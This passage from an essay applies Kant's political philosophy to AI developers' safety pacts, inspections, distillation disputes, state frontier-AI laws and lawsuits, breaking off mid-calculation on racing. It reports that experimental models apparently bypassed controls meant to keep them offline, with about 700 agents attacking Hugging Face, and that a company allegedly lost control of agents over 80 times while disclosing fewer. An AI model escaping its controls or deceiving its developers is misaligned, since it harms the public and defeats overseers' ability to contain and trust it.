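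The governments and companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on 9 November, accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Sharing alerts could still help, because a developer that hears about accidents elsewhere can better judge how careful the others are.

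Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed something closer to a lawful condition. In Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

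A framework of this kind could supply common standards and an independent body to apply them, both of which the accord and the Paris Call lack. But it doesn't exist yet, and countries would have to agree to it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, spoke in favour of "the rejection of global governance" at a summit in India that February. Kant expected states to resist a common authority in much this way, and offered the league as the best they would accept.

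### A race that inspections might prevent

Two rival countries might be able to restrain their AI programmes without a common authority. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that usually motivate a race to build superintelligence. These are that states are rational and put their own survival first, and that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage. They argue that on these assumptions a race is extremely dangerous even for the likely winner. A rival might attack before the project is finished, the developers might lose control of the system, and the few people who controlled it might overthrow their own country's democracy.

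They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma: each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs are below, with state A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect inspections could keep both sides out of a race. Inspections don't change the payoffs, but they give each side reason to expect the other to hold back.

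But the 11 per cent figure depends heavily on the payoffs, and another of their examples suggests a much higher one. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China is 20 per cent likely to build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers China's success as bad as losing control, it will build. On those assumptions, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and of a domestic seizure of power. If these raised the total risk of racing to 50 per cent, the United States would need to be only a little over 50 per cent sure that China would hold back.

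The quality of the inspections matters more as the required confidence rises. Suppose A starts with 50 per cent confidence in B, and inspectors never make false accusations but catch only 80 per cent of cheating. After a clean inspection, A's confidence rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent, which is more than enough for the payoffs in the table. A state that needs 90 per cent confidence would need inspectors who catch about 89 per cent of cheating.

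Better inspections may reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control treaties are so rare. Such treaties work best for technologies that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian ones and that are not integrated into the rest of the economy or the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres. They acknowledge that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. It would also be harder if the systems approaching superintelligence were ones that companies already sold for ordinary work.

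Good inspections would solve only part of Kant's problem. They would give each country a prudent reason to hold back, since neither would have to fear being the only one to do so. But Kant's duty to leave a lawless condition would also bind a country that expected to win the race and saw no advantage in inspections. Even if inspectors established exactly what a country had trained, the two governments could still disagree in good faith about whether it had tested the safeguards well enough. To settle such disagreements, the governments would need a court or panel whose rulings both had agreed to accept, which, on Ripstein's reading, is what Kant asks of states.

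## Kant's rules of conduct between rivals, from Perpetual Peace

Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* begins with six "preliminary articles" for states that have no common court and are still deciding whether to create one. These states may already be at war and have little reason to trust each other. Because Kant wrote the articles for a world in which others behave badly, the ideal world objection has much less force against them than against a rule chosen by imagining that everyone obeys it.

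1. *No peace treaty is valid if a party secretly reserves grounds for a future war.* Such a treaty is only a truce between parties who are too exhausted to go on fighting but mean to start again at the first good opportunity.
2. *No state may acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift.* A state is a society of people whom nobody else may command or dispose of. It isn't a possession, like the land it occupies.
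3. *States must gradually abolish standing armies.* An army that is always ready to fight threatens the neighbours, who enlarge their own armies in turn. Eventually peace costs more than a short war would, and the armies themselves become a reason to attack.
4. *No state may borrow money to pursue its conflicts with other states.* Easy credit tempts rulers who are already inclined to make war, and their eventual bankruptcy harms states that did nothing wrong. Kant has no objection to borrowing for roads or food reserves.
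5. *No state may forcibly interfere in another's constitution or government.* A lawless state sets its neighbours a bad example, but a bad example doesn't injure them and may serve as a warning.
6. *No state at war may commit hostilities that would make mutual trust impossible in a later peace.*

### What states may postpone

Kant treats Articles 1, 5 and 6 as strict. They hold whatever the circumstances, and a state violating them must stop at once. Articles 2, 3 and 4 leave some latitude, so a state may delay carrying them out as long as it keeps their purpose in view.

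Kant uses the second article to show the limits of delay. A state that has wrongly acquired another must restore its freedom. It may wait if haste would defeat the purpose, but it may not put the restoration off "to a nonexistent date". Meanwhile it may keep what it acquired when everyone considered such acquisitions lawful, but it may not acquire more in the same way. Kant calls this kind of rule a permissive law. In a footnote he complains that jurists usually treat permissions as a list of exceptions, found case by case, when they should build the condition into the law itself. A company that banned a training run and then added an exception each time a rival did something new would be open to the same complaint.

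Kant doesn't say much about why some rules apply immediately and others can be phased in. The most likely reason is that a state can stop lying, interfering and betraying people immediately and on its own, but disbanding its army overnight might invite an invasion.

### Assassins, poisoners and traitors

Kant's examples under the sixth article are employing assassins or poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender and inciting treason in the enemy state. He argues that even enemies at war must keep some trust in each other's way of thinking. Otherwise they could not make peace, and the war would become one of extermination. Such a war could destroy both sides and bring perpetual peace only "over the great graveyard of humanity", so Kant forbids it and any methods that lead to it. He adds that states which use these methods in war will keep using them in peacetime.

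Most of the acts Kant forbids in war involve a betrayal, which may explain why he forbids poison but permits cannon. A garrison lays down its arms because it believes the enemy's promise, and a traitor can do harm because his own side relies on him. If an army wins a battle, its enemy can still negotiate with it afterwards, but if it kills the men who surrendered to it, nobody will surrender to it again.

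In §57 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant turns this into a general test by requiring states to fight according to principles that always leave it possible to escape the state of nature. He also forbids them to use their own subjects as spies, shoot individuals from ambush or send agents to spread false news. His second reason for forbidding these methods is that a government that orders them would make the subjects who carry them out unfit to be citizens.

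Being in the right doesn't release a state from these limits. Kant says in the sixth article that neither side in a war can declare the other an unjust enemy, because that would require a judge and there is none. Santiago Oropeza's *Kant and the Laws of War* (2023) reports that Kant had already discussed this problem in his lectures of the 1780s. He taught from a textbook by Gottfried Achenwall that allowed poisoners and assassins in a just war. Kant seems to have objected that it is hard to establish which wars are just, since each side has reasons for thinking its own is.

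### The unjust enemy

Kant nevertheless described an unjust enemy in §60 of the *Doctrine of Right*, published two years after *Toward Perpetual Peace*. This is a state whose public words or deeds reveal a maxim that would make peace among nations impossible if every state adopted it. His example is breaking public treaties. Since this threatens the freedom of all states, he calls on them to unite and take away the offender's power to do it. They may use permissible methods as far as they are able, but may not use forbidden ones or divide up the defeated country. They may have its people adopt a constitution less inclined to war.

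The legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, attacked this idea in 1950. Šajda (2024), in *Working for Peace in Situations of Conflict*, sets out his objections. Schmitt found the definition so vague that he couldn't tell which states of Kant's own time it covered. Kant also doesn't say who decides whether a state is threatening everyone's freedom. Because a state can reveal its maxim by words alone, its neighbours might use the idea to justify a preventive war. Schmitt also thought that people who regard an enemy as unjust will see him as the worst kind of criminal and stop respecting him as an equal. Kant defends that respect elsewhere, and Schmitt considered it the best part of Kant's theory.

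Bernstein (2013), in a review of Howard Williams's *Kant and the End of War*, reports a reply based on Kant's own point that "unjust enemy" is redundant, because every state in a state of nature is in an unjust condition. Kant also rejects the idea of a just enemy, because I would wrong such an enemy by resisting it, and it would therefore not be my enemy. Williams concludes that unjust enemies are worse than other states only in degree. He also denies that Kant allows a state to attack another that has threatened its rights but not yet violated them. Santiago Oropeza supports Williams by arguing that if a permissive law covers war against an unjust enemy, Kant can allow the war without calling it just.

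Williams's position on striking first is weaker. In §56 Kant says that when one state actively prepares for war, others acquire a right of prevention. Shell (2005), in *Kant on Just War and 'Unjust Enemies'*, argues that Kant was less opposed to pre-emptive war than people often think. Cavallar (2011), in his *Commentary* on her article, thinks this claim needs clarification.

None of this answers Schmitt's question about who decides. The safest course is probably to apply the label only in cases like Kant's own example. Outsiders can compare a state's conduct with the text of a treaty it signed, but they can't check a claim that its general attitude endangers everyone. Even then, the states that unite against it would be judging their own case.

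### From states to AI developers

Like Kant's argument about the state of nature, the articles apply directly to governments but only by analogy to companies in the same country. The analogy is much stronger for some articles than for others. Kant didn't discuss commercial rivals, so any application of the articles to companies is an inference from his reasons.

The first article applies to AI developers almost unchanged. Suppose the five developers sign a pact to keep the safety norm, but one has already arranged to move its largest training runs to a subsidiary that the pact doesn't cover. Its signature is worthless from the start, and the others are worse off than if it had refused to sign, because they now rely on it. A company that openly says it will keep the norm only while others do has reserved nothing in secret, so the article doesn't rule out a published policy of matching rivals,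 such as OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors. But it forbids making an unconditional pledge while privately intending to match. Kant also holds that a peace treaty cancels every existing cause of war, even those the parties haven't yet discovered. By analogy, a developer that had signed the pact couldn't justify leaving it over something a rival did before the signing, even if the developer only found out later.

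The second article has no real counterpart among companies. Kant objected to acquiring a state because nobody owns its people, but shareholders do own a company and may sell it. Employees who dislike the new owner can resign.

Computing power is a little like a standing army. If one developer has enough chips to train past the agreed level at short notice, its rivals will want as many, and the cost of leaving the chips idle becomes a reason to use them. The comparison is imperfect because the same chips can serve customers or test safeguards, and inspectors can't tell what a company intends by counting them. In remarks published by the University of Bonn (2024), Professor Schäfer called it naive to argue that states should give up the physical means of war, since defenceless states are easy targets in a warlike world. Kant's permission to delay would likewise let a careful developer keep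 its data centres until its rivals accept limits. But it wouldn't justify using them for an untested training run past the agreed level, just as permission to keep an army doesn't justify an invasion.

The fourth article, on debt, fits AI developers less closely. Kant's worry applies in part, because a company that can repay its lenders only by winning the race will find the safety norm very hard to keep, and its collapse could hurt suppliers and savers who had no part in its decisions. But the lenders chose to take the risk, and bankruptcy courts exist to deal with the consequences, so the article gives at most a weak reason to limit what developers borrow.

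The fifth article would stop one government from using force to change how another governs its AI industry. Kant's reason for the article doesn't fit sabotage between companies, such as breaking into a rival's computers to ruin a training run. He says that a bad example injures nobody, whereas a company that trains a dangerous system without testing its safeguards puts other people at risk. Better objections to sabotage are that it is a crime, that it could make the rival's system more dangerous, and that it would give the victim good reason to keep inspectors away from its computers in future. Publishing evidence of a breach or reporting it to a regulator involves no force, so the fifth article doesn't count against holding back and responding in these ways.

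### Betrayal between developers

The sixth article is the most useful to developers, because any agreement between them will depend on what they tell one another and their inspectors. Each of Kant's examples except assassination has a close parallel among AI developers.

Breaking the terms of a surrender resembles persuading rivals to pause training and then continuing to train. Incitement to treason resembles paying a rival's engineers to copy its model weights or hide a fault in its code. Stolen weights could also give the thief a dangerous model without its owner's safeguards. An engineer who reports a breach to a regulator differs from one who takes such a payment, because she is protecting people whom her employer has no right to endanger. A developer that slipped corrupted material into shared safety data would resemble a poisoner, since others would stop using anything it gave them.

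False safety results may do the most lasting damage. In the earlier example, a clean report from inspectors who catch 80 per cent of cheating raised a country's confidence in its rival from 50 to about 83 per cent. If cheats can fake their test results well enough to escape detection in half of the cases the inspectors would otherwise catch, the inspectors catch only 40 per cent of cheating. A clean report then raises confidence to only 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63 per cent. This also hurts an honest rival, because its clean reports are now less convincing.

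Since the sixth article is strict, a developer can't excuse itself by saying that its rival cheated first. This is consistent with Kant's view that I needn't leave your belongings alone without assurance that you will leave mine alone, because the sixth article protects the possibility of gaining that assurance. If people had to observe it only once they trusted each other, they would have no way to start building that trust.

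The sixth article applies less to a developer that openly lowers its safeguards to match its rivals, because it has deceived nobody. Kant condemns the methods on his list because he thinks they inevitably lead to extermination. That reason does not cover an untested system with a 3 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, although one could argue that he forbids any method that might destroy both sides. The Kantian case against matching therefore still rests mainly on what the developer owes the public.

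If the two reckless companies publicly signed a pact and then broke it, they fit Kant's example of an unjust enemy, and the other three have a reason to act together against them. If they never promised anything, the case is weaker. The maxim "Ignore any safety norm that slows us down" would make agreement impossible if every company adopted it, but the three careful companies would be inferring that maxim from the conduct of competitors they want to see fail. In either case, the three may not respond by lying to inspectors or training without tested safeguards themselves.

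### An accusation of distillation

A September 2026 accusation of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, shows how hard these judgements are. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

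The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique. They object to its scale, to the extraction of capabilities that the American companies had restricted, and to how the Chinese companies got access. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies used proxy services called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and broke the American companies' terms of use. MiniMax allegedly also tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

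The accused companies could point out that even the agencies call the technique legitimate, but they would still have to deny or justify using disguised accounts.

According to the agencies, the Chinese companies obtained the models' answers, not their weights, and bought at least some of the subscriptions they used. That is more like breaking a seller's terms than burglary. Companies copy competitors' products all the time, so copying doesn't by itself make later trust impossible. The alleged disguise is more serious because an agreement to limit training would depend on companies truthfully declaring who is using which computers, and a company that hides behind proxies to get data might do the same to get computing power.

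Even if every allegation is true, calling the six companies unjust enemies would go too far. They would have broken private terms of use, not a public treaty. The agencies that accuse them belong to one of the rival states, and no court that both governments recognise has heard the evidence. Distillation also doesn't break the safety norm by itself. It may help a company reach the agreed level of capability sooner, but the company breaks the norm only if it trains past that level without testing its safeguards. An American developer therefore couldn't cite the accusation as a reason to stop testing its own safeguards.

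The agencies' advice to American companies also raises a problem under the sixth article. They recommend detecting suspicious accounts and sharing information about them, which seems unobjectionable, but they also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the copied data is worth less. Someone who disguises himself may lose his claim to an honest answer, as Korsgaard's murderer does, but other customers keep theirs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are distilling, and a detector flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 90 distillers and 99 innocent customers, so more than half of the people receiving altered answers will have done nothing wrong. People who later use a model trained on those answers may also suffer from its mistakes.

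Blocking the accounts would be more honest but perhaps less effective, since the agencies say the Chinese companies switch automatically to another route when one closes. They also say these companies check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures, so secret alterations may not work for long either. A developer could instead announce that it will give less detailed answers to accounts it suspects, and let customers appeal. It would then withhold valuable information from its rivals without telling anyone anything false.

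## Who may force a reckless developer to stop?

A developer that gives less detailed answers to users it suspects of copying its model is only deciding how to run its own service. Making a rival stop a training run overrides the rival's decision about its own business, so it needs a stronger justification. Kant thought such coercion could be compatible with freedom, but a competitor can rarely meet his conditions for using it.

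### Hindering a hindrance to freedom

Kant's *The Science of Right*, W. Hastie's translation of the *Doctrine of Right*, argues that coercion is consistent with everyone's freedom when it resists a wrong (6:231). Whatever resists an obstacle to an effect promotes that effect. A wrong is an obstacle to freedom under universal laws. Coercion is also an obstacle to freedom, but coercion that resists a wrong is "a hindering of a hindrance of freedom".

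Kant infers that every right comes with an authority to compel anyone who violates it. On his view, a creditor's right to repayment means that he can have the debtor forced to pay, not that he can make her feel obliged to, and forcing her is consistent with everyone's freedom, including her own. The argument seems to limit coercion to what cancels the wrong, so it could justify stopping an untested training run but not closing the rest of the company.

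Whether it justifies even that depends on whether the run wrongs anyone before an accident happens. Kant defines freedom as independence from constraint by another person's choice, so far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. Suppose a training run might have killed you, but didn't, and you never heard of it. Nobody touched your body or your belongings, and you could carry out all your plans. Kant also says I may wish in my heart to infringe your freedom as long as I don't do so. One could conclude that a risk wrongs nobody until it causes harm.

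Kant doesn't discuss risk in this passage, but his definitions give more support to the opposite view. Training a system is an external act, unlike a wish. He also thinks freedom entitles each person to be her own master, which requires more than being unharmed. A slave whose owner never beats him still lives at the owner's discretion, and people whose survival depends on whether a company tests its safeguards are in a somewhat similar position. Those who know about the danger may also have to change their plans. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, argues that the public should not have to pay for its own protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments.

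This argument would be too broad if it condemned every risk, since drivers also endanger strangers. Kant's requirement that each person's freedom be compatible with everyone's helps to distinguish permissible risks from impermissible ones. If 100 companies each claimed the freedom to impose a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 0.01 per cent. If each instead imposed the 3 per cent risk from the earlier example, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, and a catastrophe would leave nobody with much freedom.

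Kant also thinks people are innately equal, so others can't bind me to more than I can bind them to in return. Drivers expose one another to similar dangers, and all of them get to use the roads. Most people can't expose an AI company to anything like the danger it creates for them. A 3 per cent risk of catastrophe therefore plausibly violates their freedom as soon as the company imposes it, which would permit coercing the company before any accident happens.

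### Why a competitor may not do the forcing

Kant allows some coercion against wrongs, but his argument about the state of nature rules out private sabotage of an untested training run, even if the run is already a wrong. Private people have no authority to formulate, apply or enforce law for everyone else, three tasks that Ripstein (2009) distinguishes in *Force and Freedom*. John Locke's theory would give the saboteur more support. As Varden explains, Locke thought individuals have a natural right to enforce the law of nature and merely entrust that right to the state.

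A developer that sabotages a rival decides alone how much risk is too much, whether the rival has exceeded that amount, and what to do about it. The rival may honestly disagree, and it has just as much authority to sabotage the developer. Even if the developer were right about the danger, it would be imposing its own will on the rival, whereas a public authority acts under laws that bind everyone, including the company that complained.

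On Varden's reading, the state can also do things that no private person could. When people come to depend on a shared system, such as the economy or the currency, to exercise their freedom, the state must regulate that system so that they are all treated as free and equal. One could extend this duty to the computer networks that an escaped AI system might attack.

When public authorities are slow or unwilling to act, Kant doesn't return their powers to private people. He rejected revolution even against a defective constitution, because it would destroy the lawful condition in the meantime, and looked to gradual reform instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, he wanted a vigorous public sphere whose criticism of the state would prompt such reform. A developer whose complaints have no effect may therefore criticise the regulator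 publicly, but may not enforce the rules itself.

### Self-defence and the plank

Kant lets people use force against someone who unjustly attacks their lives, and even kill him before he can kill them. The law usually also allows proportionate force to defend property and other people if there is no time to get help.

An attack in July 2026 shows how narrow this exception is. About 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not justifiably have broken into OpenAI's computers a month later to prevent further tests, because by then it had time to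 go to court.

Training an advanced model usually takes weeks or months, which leaves time to ask for a court order. The exception might cover a developer that could cut a network connection to stop a rival's system from killing thousands of people within the hour. The developer would still have to justify its action to a court afterwards.

The "right of necessity" is supposed to permit force against someone who has done nothing wrong. Kant's example is a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing someone else off a plank. Kant denies that anyone could have a right to do this, since no necessity can make a wrong lawful. But he also thinks the criminal law can't punish the killing, because the uncertain threat of execution could never outweigh the man's fear of certain death by drowning.

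In *Followability, Necessity, and Excuse*, Campbell (2024) finds a tension here with Kant's claim that every murderer must die. Kant thinks punishment respects a criminal as the author of his act, and this description also fits the man on the plank. Campbell tries to resolve the tension with Onora O'Neill's requirement that people be able to follow the principles that govern them. On this approach, the state can justly punish someone for ignoring a threat only if the threat could have guided his conduct.

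A developer that endangers the public to save itself from a reckless rival has a weaker excuse than the man on the plank. Losing customers is less serious than drowning, and the law can threaten executives with prison, which most of them would consider worse than losing a race. Even a valid excuse would only protect the developer from punishment, and a court could still order it to stop. The same applies to a saboteur whose attack on a rival endangers the rival's customers, since those customers have attacked nobody.

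### What a developer may do about its rival

Holding back and responding requires the developer to take only lawful steps, and most of these don't involve coercing anyone itself.

| Step | Does the developer coerce its rival? | Who decides what happens to the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to deal with it | No, unless it breaks a contract | The developer decides only what to do with its own business |
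| Publishing evidence | No, if the evidence is honest | Customers, employees and voters |
| Reporting it to a regulator | No, but the regulator may | The regulator, and then the courts |
| Suing it | No, but the court may | A judge or jury |
| Supporting legislation | No, but the state will enforce the law | The legislature |
| Sabotaging it | Yes | The developer alone |

A company that refuses to deal with a rival can ruin it if the rival depends on its chips or software, but Kant's right to freedom doesn't include a claim to other people's help. A joint boycott is harder to justify, because competitors could use it to exclude any company they chose, and it might break competition law.

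Kant says people are free to communicate their thoughts, since listeners can decide for themselves whether to believe them. He makes an exception for falsehoods that directly deprive someone of what is hers, such as a false claim that she has signed a contract. Inventing a safety breach to take away a rival's customers might fall under this exception. Kant also says that people count as blameless until they do wrong, which suggests that a developer who accuses a rival should have to prove the accusation.

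Reports, lawsuits and lobbying may all lead to coercion, and a developer that uses them may profit as a result. Many people distrust AI companies that ask for regulation. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, complained that large technology companies "fight tooth and nail against meaningful regulation, and then cry for help". Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that the group was responding to an open letter in which dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned about the dangers of AI.

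Kant separates an act's rightfulness from its motive. Questions of right concern how one person's choices affect another's freedom, so whether a merchant profits from a sale is irrelevant to them. A developer that reports a rival's real breach out of greed does the rival no wrong, even if its motive isn't admirable. But that motive gives others a reason to check the developer's evidence.

Others can also judge the content of a law that a developer proposes. A law requiring a licence for any training run that begins after the developer's own has finished would fail Kant's test of equality, because it would impose on rivals a requirement the developer had avoided. An even-handed law can still favour large companies. A $2 million audit would take 0.4 per cent of a company's annual revenue if it earns $500 million, but only 0.004 per cent if it earns $50 billion. This may be a good reason to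 subsidise audits, but it is a poor reason to exempt smaller companies whose systems are just as dangerous.

### What three American states enforce

State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in one of certain ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

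The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which predates the signed Act, uses the same thresholds. New York's RAISE Act also uses the $500 million threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the penalties, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that only Illinois requires outside audits.

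| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and Illinois require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

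SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Unlike the safety norm, the law doesn't forbid training past a stated level without tested safeguards. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. A company could apparently write a policy of matching rivals into its framework and comply with the law by following it. In Ripstein's terms, the state applies and enforces the rule, but the company formulates much of it.

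Anyone, presumably including a competitor, may report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 also protects employees who disclose serious dangers to the attorney general, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the earlier example, most of the 50 engineers who know about a breach might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

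Illinois will come closer to giving developers assurance about their rivals. Under the engrossed bill, an auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or be paid based on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. In California, large developers send the state summaries of risks from internal use, but these are confidential, so a careful company can't use them to check on its rivals.

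The penalties in SB 53 seem too small to deter a company that expects a breach to win it the race. Amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. If a company thinks it has an even chance of getting caught, its expected fine is at most $500,000 per violation, and it has a financial reason to commit any violation worth more than that. Kant's man on the plank ignores the threat of execution for a similar reason. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

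The same amendments narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. For instance, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore seem to count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If serious risks already violate people's freedom, developers should have to report near misses too.

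### Two lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. He alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards when it tested models it knew to be dangerous, and that it misled the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

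Bonta wants the court to end the alleged practices and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Orders to end the practices could matter much more, because they would directly hinder the alleged wrong.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the same unfair competition law. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits say the companies endanger public health, interfere with people's use of their computers, and have forced the nonprofits to divert resources from other work to deal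 with the threat. As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Private groups brought this case, but it isn't private enforcement in the sense Kant rejects, because the nonprofits have submitted their judgement to a court, where the companies can answer them. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". That makes it harder to accuse the plaintiffs of inventing the danger, though Amodei was talking about AI in general rather than any one company's next model.

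One objection is that a judge who froze a whole industry under a general law on business practices would be doing the legislature's work. But courts have long applied broad standards such as reasonable care to new activities, and Congress has not regulated advanced AI. An order against all five companies would also spare each of them the fear that the other four would continue after it stopped. Its drawback is that it would treat a company that tested its safeguards the same as one that didn't.

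### Developers in other countries

None of this would stop a reckless company that trained its models abroad and did no business in the United States. The Illinois filing requirement, for example, covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Congress could also override SB 53, which provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal statute might set a stronger national standard, or it might remove the state's standard and put little in its place.

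A foreign government can regulate companies on its own territory, but neither it nor the American government speaks for everyone whom those companies' systems endanger. If the American government sabotaged a foreign company's data centre, it would be acting as judge in its own case, much as a private saboteur would, unless it faced an attack that left no time for anything else. It can instead close its market to the company, refuse to sell it chips and press for inspections. A careful developer can publish what it knows and send the evidence to the rival's own government, whose citizens are also in danger.

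## Does a reckless rival make it permissible to race?

A careful developer that can't make a reckless rival stop might try to beat it instead. It would train past the agreed level without testing its safeguards, in order to be the first to build some very powerful system. A company that merely matches its rivals may only be protecting its business. The best argument for racing is about protecting the public, and it rests on four claims:

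- Somebody will build the system soon, whatever this developer does.
- The company that gets there first will largely determine whether the system causes a catastrophe.
- The developer would build it more safely than its rival would, even in a hurry.
- Racing improves the developer's chance of getting there first by enough to outweigh the danger that hurrying adds.

If all four are true, a developer that holds back makes a catastrophe more likely.

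### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of the argument is about countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner among its supporters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Altman and Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do, though both have since called for a slower pace.

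The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a version of this argument about companies. He argues that if nobody who cared about safety had ever founded an AI company, computing would still have become cheaper, so Google, Meta and Baidu would now lead the field. In that case, AI would be one to five years less advanced, and the leading companies would have little interest in the problem of controlling it. If he is right, the danger would exist even without the careful companies, but they may have left everyone else with up to five fewer years to prepare for it.

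Supporters also say that safety researchers need the most capable models, to study and to help with their research, so slowing down would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a company that can't risk stopping when a model fails. Solving the control problem also wouldn't prevent a government from starting a war to stop its rival from winning.

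### A calculation with two developers

Suppose, using invented figures, that only one rival matters and the race ends when either company finishes. If the developer holds back, it still has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first. If it races, its chance rises to 50 per cent, but both companies hurry and take more risks.

| | Developer holds back | Developer races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer arrives first and causes a catastrophe | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 |
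| Rival arrives first and causes a catastrophe | 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.180 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| Total risk | 0.185 | 0.175 |

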